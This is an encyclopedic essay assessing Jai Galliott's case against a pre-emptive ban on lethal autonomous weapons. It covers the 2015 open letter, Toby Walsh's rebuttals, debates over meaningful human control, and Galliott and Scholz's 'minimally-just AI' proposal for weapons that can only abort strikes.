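# Jai Galliott's arguments against a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons

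## The call for a ban and Galliott's early support for it

Jai Galliott, an Australian military ethicist and former naval officer, argues against a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty that would prohibit them before they are in wide use. In the early years of the debate, he supported the organisations seeking a ban. He publicly broke with them on 30 July 2015, two days after a group of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers released an open letter in favour of a ban.

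### What a lethal autonomous weapon is

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition, though Galliott and Forge (2021) attribute nearly the same wording to the United States in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person at a control station chooses the target and decides whether to fire. But if the operator gives a small armed quadcopter a description of the people to be killed, launches it and leaves the search and the attack to the software, the quadcopter is an autonomous weapon, even if its airframe is identical to that of a remotely piloted drone.

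Some existing weapons are borderline cases. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, from 2015, describes Phalanx, a close-in weapon system with a computer-controlled gun that can detect and shoot down missiles approaching a warship by itself. It also describes a drone that circles over an area and dives into the first radar transmitter it detects. Nobody approves the individual target in either case, so a ban on everything that fits the definition would cover equipment that armed forces already had. A narrower ban would need a reason to exempt these weapons.

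### ICRAC, the Campaign and the talks in Geneva

Organised opposition began in September 2009, when a few academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). At first they asked only for an international discussion of arms control, including a possible prohibition. In a later appeal to scientists, which Sauer (2012) posted as *The Scientists' Call*, they demanded a prohibition on developing or deploying weapons that decide autonomously to apply violent force.

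ICRAC argued that robots could blur human responsibility for the use of force, and that autonomous systems built by rival states might interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict. It also argued that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge how much force was proportionate, either then or in the foreseeable future. This last argument concerns the burden of proof. ICRAC claimed that nobody had shown such machines would work, not that it had shown they were impossible. Sharkey (2013) announced in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* that the call had 272 signatures from 37 countries, including Australia, by 16 October 2013 and was still collecting more.

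ICRAC was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Seven organisations formed the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, and the public launch followed in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign, set out the coalition's demands in a 2015 article for computer scientists. The Campaign wanted a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons and requiring meaningful human control over every decision to target and kill. It did not want to stop military robotics in general, and the ban on research would cover only technology that had no other use or that its developers explicitly intended for such weapons.

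Much of the Campaign's case rested on international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch particularly doubted that a machine could judge whether harm would be excessive, because a slight change in the facts can change the answer. It also held that handing life-and-death decisions to machines is wrong in itself, and that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will go to war more readily.

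Human Rights Watch rejected regulation, the alternative that Galliott would come to prefer. It argued that if a treaty allowed autonomous weapons in certain places or for certain missions, states would be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle, and that the weapons would spread once they were legitimate. Its favourite precedent for a ban was the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons came into general use.

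The debate relied heavily on the phrase "meaningful human control", which had no agreed meaning. Article 36, a British non-profit, coined it in 2013. In 2015 Heather Roff, a political scientist working with the group, told Popular Science that everyone liked the sound of it but that what it meant was still an open question. Requiring a person to approve each shot would rule out far more than requiring a person to set the area, the time and the type of target.

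A United Nations expert raised the subject of lethal autonomous weapons in 2010 but got little response, according to Just Security's *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting*. In 2013 the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of arms, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They met in May 2014 and again in April 2015, when more than 90 countries sent delegates. These were informal expert meetings, not treaty negotiations, and the parties decided by consensus whether to continue them. Human Rights Watch reported that only the United States and Israel said outright that they were keeping the option of acquiring the weapons. A few states wanted a ban,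 and most had no formal position.

Without a new treaty, the main legal check on a new weapon is the Article 36 review, named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (not the campaign group Article 36). A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out the review itself, and no international body has to approve the result. People who trust armed forces to apply the law honestly will therefore see less need for a ban.

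### The open letter of July 2015

The letter that provoked Galliott came from AI researchers, many of whom had taken no part in disarmament politics. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI, organised it. The idea was Stuart Russell's, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who received most of the press coverage, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

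The text, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced in full, is barely a page long. The signatories thought that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, even if it was not legal. If one major military power pressed ahead, a global arms race would be almost inevitable. The weapons would then be mass-produced because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no raw materials that are costly or hard to get. They would be cheap enough to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", reaching the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. They would be well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic group. The signatories also worried that a public backlash against AI weapons would harm the rest of their field.

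Better engineering might in time answer ICRAC's doubts about whether robots can tell soldiers from civilians, but it would not weaken the arms-race argument and might strengthen it. A warlord bent on ethnic cleansing would want a machine that reliably finds the people it is ordered to find.

It is harder to show that a ban would remedy the danger. If the weapons need no scarce materials, inspectors have no equivalent of enriched uranium to look for, and the letter contains no proposal for verifying a ban. Supporters addressed part of this problem in The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built*, conceding that a ban would not stop terrorists but arguing that they would have to develop the technology themselves because they could not buy it. This answer is reasonable for arms sales but less convincing for armed quadcopters assembled from commercial parts,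 which were the letter's example.

The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" makes this narrower than the Campaign's demand, as one critic noted within weeks in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*. The proposed ban excludes ship defences such as Phalanx. But the signatories did not define "offensive", and many weapons can both defend a position and support an attack.

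Published counts of the signatories differ because they cover different groups. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, wrote of more than 12,000 "prominent people". A fortnight later Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, gave a figure of more than 2,700. In *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people as of 29 July. Galliott's total combines the two groups, while Walsh counted only the researchers, whose number had grown by about a thousand in the meantime. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The researcher count is the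 better measure of expert opinion, since most of Galliott's "prominent people" had simply added their names on a public website.

### Galliott's work up to 2015

Galliott "served briefly" as an officer of the Royal Australian Navy, in the words of the author note on Abbey's page for *Military Robots*, before he entered academic life. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Macquarie University in Sydney on the ethics of unmanned warfare (Galliott (2014), *Military robots*). Ashgate published his book *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* in 2015. He became a research fellow at UNSW, which was also Walsh's university. By 2018 he led its Values in Defence and Security Technology group at the Australian Defence Force Academy and was studying soldiers' tolerance for autonomous systems in a $1 million project for the US Department of Defense, according to the Modern War Institute's profile *Jai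 Galliott*.

Galliott's *Military Robots* makes a case for military robots and a longer case for caution. In a review of the book, the legal researcher Tim McFarland (2017) describes the case for the robots as an argument from the social contract. Citizens entrust their security to the state, which passes most of that task to its armed forces. Those forces owe it to citizens to protect them while losing as few lives and using as few resources as possible. The state therefore has a moral duty to use unmanned systems where they protect people more effectively or efficiently. McFarland objects that Galliott leaves long-standing criticisms of social contract theory unanswered, which makes it hard to tell how firm the duty is. But even a conditional duty is hard to reconcile with a ban, since a ban would forbid the weapons in cases where they protect people best.

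Galliott counters this with just war theory, the body of thought on when war is permissible and how to fight it. Robots shift risk away from the side that has them, sometimes onto civilians. They make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling public to war, and distance can make operators less reluctant to kill. In another review of *Military Robots*, Shrivastav (2017) reports that Galliott saw a strong case for keeping humans in the decision-making chain, even at some loss of fighting power. In the thesis abstract, Galliott wrote that robots may need "a much more limited combat role than often thought".

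Many of these warnings concern drones with human operators, which the proposed treaty would not cover, so they are further from the Campaign's position than they sound. On autonomous weapons, Galliott disputed one of the main arguments for a ban, the "responsibility gap", which Sparrow, the ICRAC co-founder, had developed from work by Andreas Matthias. Sparrow argued that if a machine learns from experience and changes its own rules of action, neither its designer nor its commander controls what it does closely enough to be blamed for an unlawful killing. Punishing the machine would be pointless, yet just war theory requires that somebody answer for the killing.

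Galliott replied that the theory does not require a single responsible individual. In his view, several agents can share responsibility, including institutions such as manufacturers and armed forces, and it should fall on those able to foresee and prevent the harm. This is a plausible account of who must take care beforehand, but it is less clear about who should be punished afterwards, which was the Campaign's concern on behalf of victims. McFarland also wanted an explanation of how a machine could share the responsibility, as Galliott's wording seemed to allow.

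Neither reviewer mentions a call for a ban in the book. McFarland describes reasons for caution and further regulation, while Shrivastav complains that Galliott left out the CCW and Article 36. In his exchange with Forge, Galliott later cited the book as one of the places where he had shown that the responsibility gap does not justify a ban. He was more explicit in *Responsibility and War Machines* (Galliott 2015), a chapter from the same year as the book, where he suggested that moderate regulation would "perhaps prove more important than an outright ban". His academic writing already leaned towards regulation in the year he announced his change of mind, and his 2014 thesis had a chapter on the responsibility gap.

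### What his support consisted of

The evidence that Galliott ever backed a ban comes mainly from his own account. In the July 2015 article he described himself as one of "hundreds" who supported ICRAC and the Campaign in the early days of the debate, and said his own writing on military robots had fuelled what he now called a scare campaign. He did not give a date or name any document.

Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, a news report four years later on his new Defence-funded research, gives more detail, some of it doubtful. It describes him as a "vocal supporter" of both organisations who joined thousands of academics, activists and artists in signing an open letter against "slaughterbots". That word comes from the title of a 2017 Future of Life Institute video, released two years after he had changed sides, so it cannot have been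 in anything he signed as a supporter. The reference to thousands of signatories suggests the July 2015 letter, but Galliott was attacking that letter in print within two days of its release.

ICRAC's call to scientists fits his own account better. It had hundreds of signatures, and Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* explained in 2013 that individuals could support the Campaign by responding to the call, since only organisations could join. This match is inferred from the number of signatures and the Campaign's membership rules, as neither Galliott nor Computerworld identified the document. Neither account mentions him holding office in ICRAC or the Campaign. Computerworld's headline used the word "defector", which suggests an insider who left, but by his own account Galliott was one of hundreds of supporters, and his published work had stopped short of calling for the treaty they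 wanted.

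## The 2015 article, Toby Walsh's reply and the 2016 follow-up

The headline of Galliott's July 2015 article was a call to welcome killer robots, but the word "welcome" never occurs in the text. Galliott gave four reasons for changing his mind about a ban, and closed by asking the signatories of the open letter to join him in arguing for "more effective and practical regulation" of what he considered highly automated systems. Walsh answered the four reasons one by one in The Conversation on 14 August. He treated the headline as the thesis and described Galliott as recommending offensive autonomous weapons. That was unfair to the text, though Galliott made such a reading easier by hardly describing the regulation he wanted.

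### Whether a robot can kill without human intervention

Galliott first claimed that "no robot can really kill without human intervention". He accepted that people need not oversee a lethal system while it is in use. But he argued that there is still a human in the loop, because programmers, cognitive scientists and engineers build the system, and a commander, an armed force and a government decide to use it.

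Walsh called this false and cited the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung built for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. He wrote that in automatic mode the gun identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously raise their hands.

The evidence for that mode is mixed. Velez-Green (2015) had collected the conflicting reports a few months earlier in *The South Korean Sentry*. The leader of Samsung's team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, which Velez-Green took to imply that the robot could make it. A report for the US Office of Naval Research and the roboticist Ronald Arkin both said that the gun had an autonomous function. Samsung denied it, and in 2010 a company spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green concluded that outsiders could not be sure, and that neither Samsung nor South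 Korea could admit to such a mode if it existed. His figures also cast doubt on Walsh's four kilometres, since the cameras can spot a person two miles away by day but the machine gun reaches only 800 metres.

A later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis 2, would have been a better example for Walsh. According to StrategyPage (2020), it has an automatic mode, which its maker and the South Korean military tested extensively. It is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in that mode.

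But even a confirmed killing would not have settled the dispute, because the two men meant different things by "intervention". In the usual vocabulary, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for an operator's command to fire, and "on the loop" if the weapon can fire by itself but an operator can stop it. Galliott also counted the engineers and the government as in the loop. By that standard, no weapon in history has killed without human intervention. Even a landmine has a human in the loop, because somebody designed it and somebody buried it. The signatories meant a human decision at the moment of attack, and Galliott had already conceded that weapons can attack without one.

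Walsh is therefore right about the letter, although his example is doubtful. Galliott's claim holds only as a point about responsibility. The people who build and launch a weapon remain answerable even if it chose the target, but this does not mean that they controlled whom it killed.

### Weapons that already exist

Galliott's second argument was that armed forces already had weapons of the kind the signatories wanted to ban. His example was the Australian Navy's close-in weapon systems. He thought nobody objected to them because navies use them against fast-approaching objects far out at sea, where the risk to civilians is "virtually nil". He asked why states could not rely on existing laws, which he said confined such guns to narrow circumstances.

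Walsh replied that the signatories wanted to ban only offensive weapons: "We have nothing against defensive weapons." He also argued that a weapon can be banned even if it already exists. Anti-personnel mines were in use before the Ottawa treaty banned them, and both China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the ban on those took effect in 1998. This second answer refutes Galliott's argument as he stated it. But a treaty against weapons already in service is not pre-emptive, and armed forces have more reason to resist losing equipment they own.

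The line between offensive and defensive weapons is harder to defend, as the SGR-A1 shows. Velez-Green treated it as defensive because it is stationary, has a short range and guards a border. The ban Walsh wanted would therefore allow a gun that he described as killing people without human intervention. Velez-Green worried that states would label weapons defensive while preparing to attack with them, and suggested recognising only stationary, short-range robots on borders as defensive. That test might work for sentry guns, but it would not count Phalanx as defensive, because Phalanx travels on warships.

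The critic in The Conversation who had noticed the exemption for defensive weapons suspected that it was made for political reasons, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several Gulf states had spent billions on systems such as Patriot and Phalanx and would not support banning them. Defensive weapons can also be dangerous. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three pilots. ICRAC blamed a form of control that gives operators only moments to veto an attack.

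Galliott's explanation of why nobody objects to close-in weapons is more useful than Walsh's distinction, because it concerns who else might be hit. Velez-Green reasoned similarly about Korea. There are no civilians in the demilitarized zone, so Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat every person there as an enemy. He thought the same setting would do more harm than good on the US-Mexican border. Some ban supporters later moved in the same direction. In a paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) accepted that milder forms of human control might be enough for certain defensive systems and for other weapons in very limited environments.

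But a rule based on surroundings would also keep autonomous weapons out of every town and city, so the point Galliott presented as a reason not to ban them is a good basis for restricting them.

### Thinking machines

Galliott supposed that many of the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots. He argued that such robots will never exist, perhaps because people have souls, or because some brain processes are not computations and no machine can replicate them. He thought the case for a total ban would look weak once people understood this.

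Galliott offered no evidence of what the signatories feared. Walsh replied that the letter did not mention sentience and that "even stupid AI in killer robots" would be a very bad thing. His example was a swarm of armed quadcopters, a technology he described as practically on the shelves of hardware stores.

Walsh is right. Whether a machine has experiences is a separate question from what it can do, and a quadcopter needs no experiences to find and kill a person. Even the responsibility gap, which Galliott mentioned at this point in the article, is about a lack of human control and does not depend on sentience.

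In 2016 Galliott extended the claim, writing that machines will always lack both consciousness and "genuine human-level decision-making capability". Machine consciousness is still an open question. The prediction about capability looks much weaker now that AI systems match or beat experts at many demanding intellectual tasks, although that does not prove they can weigh civilian harm against military gain in the middle of a battle. The weapons have also advanced. In Stuff (2021), Walsh described Turkish-made quadcopters about the size of a dinner plate that could carry a one-kilogram warhead and attack without a data link to an operator. By November 2026, according to activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

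### The record of past bans

Galliott wrote that UN bans are "virtually useless" because the "bad guys" ignore the rules, and told doubters to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Walsh answered that bans on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers had been very successful. He thought stigma had also limited the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, even though some states had broken those bans or stayed out of them. He said 46 million anti-personnel mines had been destroyed since the Ottawa treaty.

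The bans Walsh cites as successes vary in how well they support his argument. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the ban on such weapons. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they had barely begun to rely on them. Landmines are a better comparison because they are cheap and useful, and armies already had them in quantity.

The landmine ban's record has worsened since the two men wrote. The 1997 treaty forbids states to make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The departing states cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations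 until the war ended, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) points out that the treaty does not allow this.

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to International Campaign to Ban Landmines figures reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The organisation found new use of mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve other countries. However, 162 states are still bound by the treaty, including three that joined recently. Clearance also continues, with 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

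Casualty totals are a poor measure of whether states obey the treaty, because old mines and other explosives account for many of the victims. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. A better measure is who lays new mines. Of the five governments on the list, only Ukraine's had joined the treaty. There was also evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which are both members, but nobody has confirmed who laid them. On the whole, states that accepted the ban have kept to it while they remained members, which is hard to reconcile with the description "virtually useless".

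Galliott expected villains to break the rules. Neither he nor Walsh discussed the risk that states would legally withdraw because a hostile neighbour had never accepted the rules, as five democracies did. A ban on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure if Russia or another major power stayed out.

### Where an arms race would end

Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott had never addressed the letter's central argument, that an AI arms race would end in disaster. He wrote that anyone who criticised a proposal with such broad support needed to explain what endpoint they proposed instead.

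The complaint is fair, because Galliott wrote nothing about cheap weapons reaching warlords or about rival powers copying each other. If bans are as useless as he believed, the arms race will go ahead, and he should have explained how regulation would slow it or why the result would be tolerable.

However, Walsh had shown only that stopping the arms race would be good, not that a treaty would stop it. He also overstated the support for a treaty. He listed the US Department of Defense as a backer "for the time being", although the United States, like Israel, had openly kept the option of acquiring the weapons.

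### Galliott's 2016 article

Galliott returned to the subject after the third CCW expert meeting, held in Geneva in April 2016. His opinion piece appeared in the Sydney Morning Herald, and UNSW Newsroom republished it. He reported that delegates had made little progress towards defining an autonomous weapon, let alone agreeing on how to regulate one. (He misdated the CCW to 1949, the year of the Geneva Conventions, but nothing in his argument depends on this.)

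He put much of the blame on the Campaign. He said it had used "alarmist language" to bring the issue before the UN and then had to hedge its claims, which left people confused about what the weapons could do. He also accused the UN and its disarmament research institute of letting Campaign members "dominate the thought process", so that humanitarian concerns took priority over discussion of international security.

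Galliott quoted no alarmist statement, so the first charge is hard to assess. The charge of domination has some support, since a Kotaku Australia preview of the meeting described civil society experts as "playing a leading role" in explaining meaningful human control. But the delegates could not make formal decisions there, and by Galliott's own account, the Australian, Canadian and American delegations simply reaffirmed their commitment to Article 36 reviews. The Campaign had supplied much of the vocabulary but had not brought its treaty any closer. In *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'*, written during the same week, Walsh (2016) called the UN "the international talking shop", which suggests he did not think his side was in charge.

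In 2015 Galliott had dismissed bans as useless, but in this article he feared that new international rules might curtail weapons that promised to spare troops physical and psychological injury, "possibly to the detriment of advanced states". These positions are consistent only if a ban would restrain law-abiding states and nobody else. That argument is better than the one about bad guys, and it is close to the Baltic states' reasons for leaving the mine treaty. It assumes that autonomous weapons are so valuable that going without them is a serious handicap, which Galliott asserted but did not demonstrate.

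### Control by people who are not there

In 2016, Galliott argued chiefly that humans "remain very much in meaningful control" of autonomous weapons, even if they are absent at the moment of the attack. He supported this with the same point about programmers and engineers that he had made the year before, in nearly the same words. But he now adopted the ban supporters' standard of meaningful control and declared that the weapons already met it.

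They do not meet it in the form that Article 36, the British group, first proposed. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, sets out the group's three requirements in an article for the Modern War Institute. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing each target and the weapon's effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. An engineer who finished the software years earlier knows nothing about the target area and does not start the attack.

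Trabucco herself thinks these requirements are too narrow. She argues that having an operator approve each attack cancels the advantage of autonomy, and that people also exercise judgement when developers set a system's limits and planners decide where to use it. But she does not claim that these stages together amount to meaningful control, which Galliott needed to show.

Tim McFarland, who had reviewed Galliott's book and later wrote a chapter with him on meaningful human control, stated the idea more carefully in a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous control is human control*. He argued that software consists of instructions written by people, so a weapon running it carries out a decision process that people defined in advance. On this view, a commander deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is choosing between a live human decision and an earlier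 one, and the machine never takes over the decision.

McFarland drew a stricter conclusion from this than Galliott, who treated control as something that comes with every machine people build. He held that control is meaningful only if people take the measures needed to keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law. In his view, armed forces may rely on autonomy only as far as they can show that it allows such control, and in some cases they will need a person directly involved.

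Machines that learn are a problem for both versions. A reader of McFarland's post objected that programmers can hardly control what a weapon learns once they have finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to limit what the weapon could learn and verify that its behaviour stayed within those limits. It was still an open question whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned something significant. Galliott put "unpredictable" in quotation marks and wrote that the behaviour of such systems only seems unpredictable on the surface. If he is wrong, designing such a weapon gives people little control over it.

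Not all supporters of meaningful human control require a person to fire every shot. According to a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the concept "is not, and has never been, an argument for direct physical control". It covers rules and processes that people establish before, during and after a war. Amoroso and Tamburrini objected to a Dutch proposal because it would leave a weapon unrestrained after deployment, which they found especially troubling where civilians are present. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far in advance a person can decide, and in what surroundings.

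A commander who releases a weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes knows nearly everything that bears on the attack. If he releases the same weapon over a town for a week, he knows less, because civilians will come and go after his decision. The main fault of Galliott's formula is that it counts both cases as meaningful human control. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explores a more demanding possibility, in which people authorise a weapon's actions in advance through a kind of contract. A commander would then at least have to state the conditions under which the weapon may act.

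### National regulation

Galliott feared that trying to define autonomy and meaningful human control to suit a complete ban would distract countries from "local regulatory action" and might hold back weapons that could be valuable in controlled environments away from civilians. His 2015 remarks on close-in weapons rest on the same idea. Article 36 reviews are well suited to distinguishing between environments, since a reviewer can find a weapon lawful at sea and unlawful in a city.

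But a review does not control who copies or buys a weapon. A cheap armed quadcopter could pass and still reach the warlords the open letter's signatories had in mind. The United States, one of the three countries Galliott named as committed to these reviews, has never ratified the protocol that contains Article 36, so it reviews its weapons under its own policy. The 2016 article adds nothing about the arms race to the 2015 one.

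For now, states have an arrangement close to the one Galliott preferred. Before the CCW conference of November 2026, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. ABC News reported that the parties instead agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

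## Building restraint into weapons instead of banning them

In his 2015 and 2016 articles, Galliott called for regulation but hardly explained what armed forces should do differently. He was more concrete in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), written with Jason Scholz, an electrical engineer and chief scientist of the Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, which works for the Australian Department of Defence. Galliott and Scholz proposed putting AI into weapons solely to stop them from hitting people and places that the law protects. They called this minimally-just AI, or MinAI, and argued that there was a moral imperative to develop it.

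### A check that can only stop an attack

Under the proposal, people choose the target through the usual military process and give it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its sensor examines the area. If the software recognises a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender that the planners did not expect, the weapon drops the order and follows a failsafe instruction. The design does not let it pick a different target. Planners could also store the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites in the weapon. Engineers hard-code these rules in advance, leaving the software little to interpret.

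Galliott and Scholz contrasted this with the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. When a robot's tactical software proposes a lethal action, the governor tests it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which Arkin expressed in formal logic. The governor must determine whether the action is permissible overall, including whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Galliott and Scholz called this kind of system maximally-just AI. They granted that it might carry out a morally necessary attack that its engineers had not foreseen. But they thought that so much interpretation would introduce fatal errors, that nobody could properly question a neural network's decisions, and that operators who relied on such a system might lose their own moral skill.

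A better argument for MinAI does not depend on their doubts, some of which reflect the much weaker AI of 2018. If the governor wrongly approves an attack, people die because of the machine's judgement, but if MinAI misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the check. A false alarm stops a lawful strike, and troops under fire may die waiting for it, but it does not directly kill a protected person.

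This argument assumes that people will choose targets as carefully as before. A planner who trusts the missile to detect a hospital may spend less time checking the map. In a later handbook chapter, *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), Galliott and Scholz listed complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the idea's possible consequences.

The proposal also expanded the role of Article 36 reviews. Adding MinAI to an existing weapon would change how it functions, so the state would have to review it again. Galliott and Scholz suggested making MinAI a recommended standard in these reviews and sharing the code and images openly, so that poorer countries could afford it and arms companies that ignored it would face moral pressure. This is far more specific than the "local regulatory action" of 2016, although a recommended standard would not be binding.

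### The bridge at Grdelica

Galliott and Scholz listed incidents that AI in weapons might prevent. Some, such as drivers running down pedestrians, have little to do with MinAI as they designed it. In the most relevant one, a guided bomb struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. They did not name the place, but the description fits Grdelica in Serbia, where NATO hit a train on 12 April 1999. Human Rights Watch (2000) put the civilian death toll at 20.

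A committee of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, examined the attack. One of the aircrew was guiding the bomb from many miles away, using a screen about five inches across. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the train appeared with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied NATO's video, concluded there had been considerably more time. The committee thought that even on his estimate, the time available to react was probably less than seven or eight seconds.

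Software that monitors the whole image could use those seconds better than a person staring at the aim point, but only if it were looking for trains. A passenger train carries no protective symbol and is not a fixed site, so a check limited to symbols, listed places and surrenders would have let the bomb continue. Engineers could add a rule to abort whenever a train comes into view. That might sometimes spare a military supply train, but little would be lost, since the bridge would still be there after the train had passed. Grdelica therefore supports building restraint into weapons, but with a longer list of things to avoid. The software would also have to detect the train while the bomb could still steer somewhere harmless.

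The second bomb is a weaker example for MinAI. After hitting the train, the crew aimed at the other end of the bridge, which Wenz estimated to be only 50 metres long. Smoke and cloud covered the target, the train had slid forward, and the bomb hit the train again. The smoke might have defeated a camera-based check too, whereas an order to stop after hitting a passenger train would have worked without any AI. The committee was divided on whether the second launch was reckless but recommended no investigation. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack, because a person chose the target and guided both bombs. It would also have left NATO free to add a safety check.

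### False symbols and fooled cameras

The obvious way to abuse MinAI is to paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz pointed out that this is perfidy, which international humanitarian law already forbids, and that armed forces could expose false sites by checking them with the Red Cross. More importantly, they argued, the weapon reacts only to unexpected symbols. If planners have seen the red cross and judged it false, they can set the weapon to treat it as expected, and the strike goes ahead. The system would keep a log for later investigation.

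This fix creates a new loophole, because a commander who wants to bomb a real hospital can also mark its symbol as expected. MinAI therefore protects against mistakes but not deliberate crimes, although the log might help convict the commander afterwards. False surrenders would be harder to handle than false symbols, because there is no register of people who have surrendered.

Image recognition can also fail when somebody tampers with what the camera sees. Galliott and Scholz discussed an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. An enemy might similarly hide a red cross from a weapon or paint one that only the weapon would detect. In response, Galliott and Scholz cited a second experiment, in which a system recognised the stop sign every time when it first had to find the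 sign in the scene, as a weapon would. The first team had skipped that step by cropping its pictures by hand.

The second result offers limited reassurance, because the marks were designed to fool a different kind of system, and an enemy would design them to fool the one in the weapon. Galliott and Scholz accepted that more research was needed and thought open access to the code and images would help find weaknesses. In any case, hiding a symbol would remove only the protection that MinAI had added, and people would still have to choose the hospital as a target before the weapon could hit it.

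### Whether a ban would forbid MinAI

Galliott and Scholz argued that a ban on AI in weapons might prevent such life-saving technology. This objection applies to the Campaign only if it wanted to ban all AI in weapons. They wrote that it appeared to want "a complete ban on AI in weapons", citing as evidence a letter sent to Australia's prime minister in November 2017 and the *Slaughterbots* video.

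The letter is easy to read this way because its subject line referred to a ban on "the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence" and its signatories asked Australia to take a stand "against weaponizing AI". But the signatories, Walsh and 121 other experts, objected to weapons that remove "meaningful human control" over selecting targets and using lethal force, as Computerworld reported. Galliott and Scholz themselves quoted the letter's warning that machines, not people, would determine who lives and dies, whereas with MinAI people choose whom to attack.

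The Campaign's own demands were narrower too. Human Rights Watch had already ruled out a general ban on military robotics in 2015. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia out of the loop*, a report for one of the Campaign's Australian members, defined the weapons to be banned by their ability to select and engage a target without meaningful human control. She even welcomed a Defence project to advise operators in near-real time on the law and ethics of a strike, because it would assist human decisions. Galliott and his colleague Austin Wyatt later quoted a similar definition of killer robots in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021).

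Ban supporters still make this distinction. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of the group's work on the loss of meaningful human control over force, and lists its research on other military AI separately. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. A missile that people aim at a chosen target, and that can itself only call off the strike, would be lawful under all these proposals.

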